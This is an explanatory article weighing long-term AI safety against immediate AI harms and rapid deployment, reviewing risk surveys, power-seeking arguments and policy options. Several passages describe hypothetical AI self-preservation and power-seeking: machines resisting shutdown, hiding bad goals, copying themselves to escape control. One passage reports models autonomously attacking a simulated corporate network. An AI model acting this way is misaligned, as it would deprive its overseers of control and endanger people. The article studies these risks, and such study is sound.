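# Long-term AI safety as a policy priority: early caution, immediate harms and rapid deployment

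## The claim and the two priorities it is compared with

Long-term AI safety is work to prevent severe and lasting harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable or more widely used than today's. Much of it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but the field also covers lesser disasters whose effects would last for decades. "Long-term" refers to how long the consequences last, so the field includes dangers that may be near.

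Advocates of long-term AI safety argue that governments should address the long-term dangers of AI now, alongside the harms it already causes, because careful early action can still steer the technology toward benefit.

The claim calls for early caution but does not put long-term dangers ahead of present ones. Early caution means measures that a government or company takes before anyone has proven a danger: safety research, testing, disclosure rules, staged release or slower development. A research grant costs a government very little money, while slower development delays every benefit that AI might bring, so a person can accept the claim for testing and reject it for slower development.

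Two other priorities compete with long-term safety. One is dealing with the harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes, wrongful denials of benefits and lost work. The other is rapid deployment, which means building and spreading AI as fast as possible so that its benefits arrive sooner. Its supporters stress what people lose by waiting. For example, a treatment that arrives two years late can't help patients who died in the meantime.

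Few people think only one of the three priorities matters, but people disagree about which should get the next unit of a scarce resource. The table shows what a government would do with that unit under each priority.

| Priority | Next unit of money | Next unit of staff | Next unit of legislative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term AI safety | Research on how to test and control more capable systems | Specialists who examine new models for dangerous abilities | Duties on developers to test their strongest models and disclose the results |
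| Immediate harms | Enforcement of existing law, and support for people who lose work | Investigators who audit the systems that employers, banks and benefits offices use | Rights of appeal against automated decisions, and penalties for fraudulent deepfakes |
| Rapid deployment | Data centres, electricity supply and adoption in public services | Officials who speed up permits and approvals | Repeal of rules that slow the release or use of AI |

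Deciding where the next unit of resources should go is different from deciding which problem is worst. A minister might think that immediate harms deserve most of the budget and still give the next million to long-term safety, because so few people work on it that a small sum can achieve a lot. Another might consider extinction the most important risk and still fund fraud investigators, because nobody can name a safety project worth the money. The three resources also differ in how quickly they can be replenished. A treasury can borrow money, but it cannot quickly train people to understand the newest models, and a legislature that spends a session on one AI bill may not get to another for years.

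Some spending fits more than one row. The UK government (2025) pays for a large testing team at its AI Security Institute, which helps companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. Ministers argued for this safety measure on deployment grounds, presenting it as a way to get AI into energy and public services.

### How the quarrel arose

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned the public about machines more intelligent than people. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes their statement that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large technological risks, published an open letter in which thousands of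 researchers and others called for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". The accompanying research agenda covered both near-term problems, including unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and the long-term problem of controlling superintelligent machines.

The sides had hardened by the next year. Baum (2016) described one group of experts who wanted action against superintelligence even if it was centuries away, because the catastrophe could be so large, and another who thought the fear premature and preferred to work on existing AI. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, had just called the worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her remark is an early form of the distraction claim, which is that talk of existential risk draws concern, money or law away from immediate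 harms. Baum thought that governments could and should tackle both.

Chatbots brought the argument to a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, which asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. Its hundreds of signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a priority worldwide, "alongside other societal-scale risks" like pandemics and nuclear war.

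The word "alongside" in that sentence is easy to misread. The signatories compared extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention biased decisions or fraud, so a reader could not tell whether they thought governments should deal with these harms earlier, later or at the same time. Critics supplied their own interpretation, and in June 2023 the journal *Nature* responded with an editorial entitled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

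Safety was a focus of the international AI conferences of 2023 and 2024, but Brookings noted that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. Brookings approved of the shift, arguing that resources were limited and other harms were more urgent.

The dispute returned in the autumn of 2026, in general magazines as much as in journals. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in *The Nation* on 14 September, argued that recent reports of AI's destructive power called for fear and aggressive regulation. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), published in Britain the same day, took the opposite view, arguing that people who work in AI have mostly predicted wrongly and that their jobs make them less reliable commentators. Ten days later, *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already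 Here* (Marcetic, 2026), in *Jacobin*, argued that nobody needs to wait for a catastrophe to see what AI is doing to society. *The Nation* and *Jacobin* both belong to the American left, so the division does not simply follow party. In November the business press covered the dispute too, when *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026) reported that complaint from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school.

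### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Researchers in this debate have often divided AI problems into "near-term" and "long-term" as though each term had a single meaning. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) reviewed the definitions in use and found that even a single author could define the two terms inconsistently. One guide to careers in AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced.

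They separated four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** whether the problem comes from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem fairly well or must speculate about it.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider effects of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

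AI issues vary by degree in how advanced the systems are, how soon their effects arrive, how well understood those effects are, and how large they are. "Near-term" is shorthand for current systems with immediate, fairly well understood effects of any size. "Long-term" is shorthand for advanced systems with distant, speculative and very large effects. These traits are grouped together because looking for the largest possible effects usually means accepting more speculation. But many problems fit neither label. Prunkl and Whittlestone were most concerned about the lasting effects of systems already in use, such as an unjust algorithm that entrenches inequality for generations. They thought researchers had neglected these effects because neither label covered them.

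The labels also lead people to argue about different questions. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for existential risk from AI. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to rebut him in 2016 by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to succeed, which a survey about dates could not settle.

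People disagree about AI priorities because of their values as well as their factual beliefs. Someone who believes that society owes the most to its worst-off members may choose to work on discrimination however likely a catastrophe is. Even if two people agree on every moral question, the one who expects very fast progress in AI has a reason to prepare for advanced systems that the one who expects slow progress doesn't have.

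### Job losses, deepfakes and network attacks

Job losses are spread along all four dimensions. A translator whose client switches to software already on the market suffers an immediate, non-speculative harm from a current system. If employers across a whole economy replaced workers faster than new work appeared, the harm would be very large, would depend partly on systems that do not yet exist, and would be hard to forecast. Job losses also expose a weakness in the scheme, because "impacts" covers both when a harm begins and how long it lasts. A worker can lose a job tomorrow and earn less for the next thirty years. Duration often matters more to a government, because it determines whether workers need temporary income support or the tax and training systems need rebuilding.

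Election deepfakes are fabricated recordings or images that show candidates saying or doing things they never did. The capability already exists, and the impact can come within hours. Certainty is mixed because investigators can often establish that a fake circulated but can rarely show that it changed enough votes to matter. Extremity ranges from the small harm of one false clip in a local race to a public that no longer believes any recording, which might take a generation to repair. A law against deceptive clips in the last weeks of a campaign deals with individual clips but may do little about this wider loss of trust.

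AI that breaks into computer networks unaided fits the old labels worst. The UK's AI Security Institute measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. Eight months later, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved a much harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find their own.

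The institute had spent five months on the range, with help from a security firm, and its chief executive said he had expected it to hold for much longer. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In the institute's view, the results support the "Critical" rating for cyber capability that OpenAI gives both models. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

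Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real break-in. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. Live defenders might have stopped many of these runs, because fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed, but an attacker who pays $168 a try can afford to fail often.

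On the four dimensions, this is a current capability whose effects could be immediate and possibly extreme, since hospitals and power companies also depend on networks. The evidence is strong for the simulation and weaker for a live target. In July 2025, Brookings had argued that AI firms were "not very close" to a system with capabilities that could threaten people, referring to general intelligence. A hacking test does not settle when general intelligence will arrive, but it does show that AI could pose a severe danger before then.

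Network attacks are already an immediate harm as well. A week before the institute published its results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Those attackers relied on cheap open models and exploited old, familiar weaknesses. Zero Energy suggests what they could do if the ability of the strongest models spread without the safeguards. A government that hires a network defender this year is therefore working on both a present harm and a long-term danger.

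### One catastrophe or many smaller harms

Even existential risk is only partly a long-term concern. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

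Most writing on the subject has assumed the decisive path. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". The standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a superintelligent machine causes a catastrophe without malice because it has a badly chosen goal, making paperclips. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so this machine prevents people from turning it off and converts everything it can reach, including them, into paperclips.

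Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative path to climate change, in which minor emissions add up to a large total. In her account, a small failure spreads through connections between systems, and each system that relies on the faulty output amplifies the error. Past some threshold, the whole changes state abruptly, as glass does under rising pressure. Partial recoveries may happen along the way, but society gradually loses resilience, its ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

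Her worked example is an imagined 2040 in which today's job losses and deepfakes have worsened. Fabricated material has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. A healthy society could cope with any one of these problems, but they arrive together, and each makes the others harder to repair.

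The 40% is part of this thought experiment, not a forecast. Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical thresholds lie, so she shows that such a path is coherent but not how likely it is. Societies have also survived wars and depressions that did far more damage than AI has so far.

Still, the distinction changes how a government might count its spending. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some spending on immediate harms is also spending on existential risk, and officials would give priority to addressing harms that weaken the institutions that everything else depends on. Kasirzadeh grants that not every social harm is of that kind. If the decisive hypothesis is right, a country could eliminate deepfakes and retrain every displaced worker and still have no protection against a machine it cannot switch off.

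## The argument for early caution, premise by premise

The case for acting early on AI's long-term dangers has five premises:

1. Advanced AI may do severe and irreversible harm, with a probability too high to ignore.
2. The outcome depends on choices that are still open.
3. Some of these choices cost less, or achieve more, if governments and companies make them early.
4. People already know enough to pick measures that are likely to help.
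5. The gain from those measures exceeds their cost in lost benefits and in attention taken from other problems.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The modest one is that long-term safety deserves a share of a government's money, staff and legislative time, and the strong one is that it comes first. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) needs only the modest conclusion, since it places extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) draws the strong one. It holds that avoiding extinction requires every relevant company and government to halt the race to superintelligence.

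A measure with small downsides can be justified by weaker premises than one with large downsides. A government can justify funding a testing team if it believes that a serious danger is possible and that tests might reveal it. Before halting work on the strongest systems, it must also believe that the halt would hold and that the benefits would outweigh the downsides.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

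The best-known estimate comes from the research group AI Impacts, which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reports that four wordings of the question produced similar medians, one of which reached 10%.

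The survey has had critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discussed it in the context of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. The results of such a survey also depend on who answers. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are unusually worried about it. In the 2026 study, the audience of a Harvard event on the subject answered a close variant of the question, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

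Newer surveys specify an outcome and a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a standing panel's separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. The panel consists of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, letting them read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveys national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired generals and admirals. The Future of Life Institute supported that survey, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) discloses.

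| Survey | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median expert 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median expert 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | One AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median expert 62% |
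| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion of losses, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Institute for Security and Technology | AI kills at least 10 million people | 2050 | 40% of respondents said 5% or more |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. A cyberattack could cost $100 billion and leave civilisation intact, so the 21.5% figure does not estimate the risk of extinction. The forecasting panel's median expert put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Experts expect some kind of AI disaster fairly soon and think a civilisational one is much less likely, though far from impossible.

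Some people who work on safety at AI companies give higher numbers. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

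Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a number like 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data support. Nobody can derive the figure from a record of past extinctions, and Saeri and colleagues likewise describe their own results as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Such estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a 2% risk from a 10% one. But they make it hard to argue that the risk is one in a million, because anyone who says so must explain why so many informed people are wrong by a factor of ten thousand or more.

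### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The rest see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect it to develop drives such as self-preservation. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI.

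Respondents who worried about AI risk had also read different things from those who didn't. Some 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in the case for AI risk. Field concludes that unfamiliarity with such ideas contributes to scepticism. Worry about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers. The sample was small, with a response rate of about 10% and only around ten safety researchers. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks, so many of the sceptics accepted at least the modest conclusion.

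Optimists and pessimists on the forecasting panel both thought that fast progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Panelists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

### The dispute over power-seeking

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two routes to extinction. In the first, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, for example by using it to design a pathogen. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests. The main argument for the second route is that such a system would seek power.

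The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave this argument its best-known form. He argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems that have the wrong goals but still look attractive to use. Some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost power altogether. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

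Much of this rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek survival and resources for the same reason as Bostrom's paperclip machine. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that although power may well be useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, still less that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

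For an AI to cause a catastrophe, its values must be badly wrong. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has the wrong goals but threatens nobody. Real systems have picked up mistaken goals in training. One, rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys and neglected the chests they were meant to open. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

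Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues did so by counting the outcomes an agent might prefer. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent can end up in one of seven states, and only one of them is being shut down. If seven different values are assigned to the states at random, shutdown receives the highest value one time in seven, so the agent has a reason to stay on under most possible sets of values. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

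Thorstad makes three objections. First, an agent that avoids being switched off need not want to rule anyone. Second, by the same counting, the problem would be trivial to fix. Engineers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep forever, and most sets of values would then favour going there. If a clever agent would see through the trick, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. Third, training does not pick values at random. A decent person who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, but having many ways to harm her does not make him more likely to do so.

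These objections seriously weaken the claim that a wide range of AI systems will probably seek catastrophic power. Early caution needs only the weaker claim that one very capable system might do so, with a probability high enough to deserve attention, and Thorstad does not try to show that this probability is negligible. A chatbot's reply to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence about what a system will do over weeks of unsupervised work, and Thorstad notes that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them. His objections do not address the misuse route. They have more force against the strong conclusion, because he asks that the argument be as strong as the policy interest it has attracted, and expensive measures need better support than cheap ones.

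### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the danger on broader grounds. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They argue that there are separate limits on how fast AI methods can be invented, turned into products and adopted by people and firms, so they expect large effects on the economy and society to take decades. In the meantime, they expect people to stay in charge and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

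"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks it discusses, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. The paper compares such a risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% estimate for nuclear war is different, because no observation today can reveal what leaders will do in a future crisis.

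*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions behave and doesn't show what kind of technology they are adopting. It argues that earlier inventions gave human minds better tools, while AI can do the thinking itself. Chess is one of its examples. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human partner no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor had attributed such cases to the computer's speed and argued that in many other fields people already perform close to the best that anyone could. As a counterexample, the reply cites predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods stalled at around 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

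The reply is right about human limits, which AI has now passed in several fields. Its case on adoption is weaker, and it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the labour market in 2035. But more broadly, their essay is hard to use against early caution because it describes what they see as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. Someone can think AI will most likely turn out like electricity and still see a 5% chance of disaster. Most of the forecasting panel seem to think this way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

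The asteroid comparison even supports the case for early work. When astronomers estimated a 2% chance of impact, they took more measurements, although the true figure might have been zero. A government that funds research into whether advanced AI can escape control would be doing the same. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy, and they recommend resilience as the main protection against catastrophes. They object to drastic interventions that assume superintelligence will be hard to control.

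### How low a probability is enough?

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The worse error determines who must prove the case. With AI, the worse error is to dismiss a real threat to everyone alive, so Price places the heavier burden of proof on those who want to set the threat aside.

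His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but the engineers whom Richard Feynman questioned afterwards put it at about 1 in 100. The engineers had few launches to learn from, and Price uses this to answer the complaint that AI risk estimates lack data. Decision-makers have to rely on rough expert judgment whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. For a technology that could kill everyone, he suggests that the highest acceptable risk might be that of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

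A one-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 800 expected deaths. A government might reasonably pay for some research to prevent 800 deaths, but it would hardly halt a useful technology to do so. Price's rule therefore supports studying the danger more clearly than it supports any particular remedy.

The standard objection is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However implausible the promise, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet. By the same reasoning, anyone could block any invention by describing a big enough catastrophe. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry in general but thinks it irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny.

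Another answer is to count only people alive today, which caps the stakes at about 8 billion lives. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them all amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death, which nobody needs to act on. The mugger's argument works only when the stakes can grow without limit, as they do when the calculation includes trillions of people who might be born in the future.

The case for early caution doesn't depend on counting those future people. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. The forecasting panel's figures for 2050 give a 5% chance of losing at least 800 million people if progress is rapid, which is at least 40 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance if it is slow, which is at least 8 million.

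Suppose an $8 billion research programme would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%. It would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $10,000 each. If it achieved only a thousandth of that reduction, each life would cost $10 million, and many ordinary health programmes would save lives for less. The result depends heavily on how much a given amount of research lowers the risk, known as safety productivity, which nobody has measured.

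The strong conclusion depends more on future generations. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist regards extinction as far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it also prevents all later lives, and so may put existential risk first even when its probability is low. That reasoning brings back the unlimited stakes that Pascal's mugging depends on. Longtermism and concern about AI risk also support each other less than people often assume. Thorstad points out that many longtermists name AI as the century's largest existential risk, so doubts about that risk weaken the case for longtermism and make work on poverty and global health look relatively better.

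### Are the important choices still open?

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. If this view is true, early caution is wasted effort. A version of it is common among AI companies. *An International Agreement* reports that Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race to superintelligence because he believed the race would happen without him. Each company may be right that its own withdrawal would change little, but the companies could have a large effect if they acted together.

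In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed a way around the problem called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The aim is to change the order in which inventions arrive, even if most useful ones will arrive eventually. For example, if hospitals get AI that repairs software flaws a year before criminals get AI that exploits them, criminals can do much less damage than if the order were reversed.

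Protective and dangerous inventions can't always be told apart. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Nobody could have sped up the protective invention and held back the dangerous one, because they were the same system. In such cases, the remaining choice is who gets access and with what safeguards.

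Governments can make that choice. On 12 June 2026, the United States suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The overall pace of AI development is much harder to change. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that a good outcome is "not guaranteed" and that society may need the option to buy time. They said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The premise that choices remain open is therefore well supported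 for access and safeguards, but for the speed of the whole field it depends on tools that don't yet exist.

### Is it too early to know what helps?

Many experts think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, is too distant for work on it to be useful now. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the forecasting panel's median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039.

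Even 2050 leaves little time to negotiate treaties, set up new agencies and train specialists, and AI has advanced at least as fast as the panel expected. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

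A more serious objection is that early work may prepare for the wrong systems. Bostrom's paperclip machine takes its single goal literally, whereas the systems developed since learn from vast amounts of human writing and can explain why the paperclip plan is a bad idea. Thorstad draws on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow to argue that we can infer almost nothing about what an AI will want without substantial assumptions about how people build and train it. Safety research that depends on such assumptions can lose much of its value when designs change.

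Other measures depend on them much less. A government can protect model files from theft, require companies to report accidents, train officials to run tests and keep hospitals working through a network failure without knowing how the next generation of AI will work. Experts also believe that available measures would help. In a study by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated that without further action, 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with catastrophe defined to include losses of $100 billion. With practical mitigations in place, only five risks stayed above 10%, although all 24 stayed above 5%.

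The premise is much weaker for drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, the main problems would be familiar ones like inequality, and policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. Someone proposing a long halt therefore has to know more about future AI than someone proposing a test.

### Would later checkpoints be enough?

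Some people accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but see no need to prepare now. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was trying to destroy them and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

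Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, reconstruct the argument as follows. Before a superintelligence can threaten humanity, people must build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and lose the ability to shut it down. People can intervene at each of these checkpoints, so humanity can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

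Advocates of early caution think that checkpoints offer little protection once a superintelligence exists. By definition, it would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons systems that nobody had given it access to, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Power grids and banks might also come to depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would do enormous damage.

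This rebuttal assumes a system already superior at nearly everything. An alert security team or cutting the power might work well against a weaker one. But some of the abilities Swoboda and colleagues listed have arrived long before superintelligence. The computer scientist Dawn Song wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the strongest AI agents can already discover and exploit flaws in real software.

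The most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. Stopping there requires people to recognise that the next system is dangerous, which is hard because new abilities often surprise even the developers. People also have to cooperate in not building it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

It is still true that people will have several real opportunities to stop, which supports the premise that the outcome is open. But the argument doesn't justify waiting, because people may be unable to use an opportunity they haven't prepared for. A government that wants to stop a dangerous project in 2035 will need tests that detect the danger, inspectors who can run them and agreements that rivals trust. Someone has to prepare these in advance, which is a form of early caution.

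### Would fixing human failings be enough?

Others argue that AI is dangerous only because of people. Developers cut corners, users trust machines too much, criminals misuse them and regulators favor their friends. These failings are worth correcting whether or not AI could ever cause extinction. If the danger cannot arise without them, correcting them removes it, and there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence and takeover.

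Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first step. Several research groups working separately might each publish a harmless result, with the danger appearing only when someone combines them. A defender could answer that failing to foresee the combination is also a human failing. But then every harm from technology counts as human failing, and advising people to correct it gives them no guidance.

The last step fails too. People can't correct the most important failings unless they know which ones could lead to catastrophe, and they learn this by studying catastrophic scenarios. Some failings may also be impossible to correct in time, and with superintelligence there may be no second attempt. Leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one side must be badly wrong, which suggests that humanity is poor at judging it.

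The argument is still right that careless design, overconfidence and malice cause many serious risks from AI. A government that tackles these causes reduces both present and future dangers, which is a good reason to combine the two kinds of work where possible.

### Where the rival priorities disagree

People who would deal with immediate harms first mostly reject the premise that the benefits of early caution outweigh its drawbacks, because they think work on long-term safety takes attention from people AI is already hurting. Many also doubt that the danger is likely enough to matter. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for example, has called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Few people in this group are determinists, since laws against biased or fraudulent AI make sense only if public choices can change how the technology develops.

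Supporters of rapid deployment reject the same premise about gains and losses, but on the grounds that delay deprives people of AI's benefits. Some also deny that acting early takes less effort, because they expect safety problems to become easier to solve once engineers can work with the finished systems. Those who argue that a rival country will build whatever their own country holds back reject the premise that the outcome is still open, at least for any government acting alone.

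## Acting early and waiting to learn

A strong argument for waiting to regulate AI is that everyone will know more later, but by then it may be too late to change much. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher, wrote a 1980 book about how governments struggle with this choice, which people now call the Collingridge dilemma.

### The Collingridge dilemma

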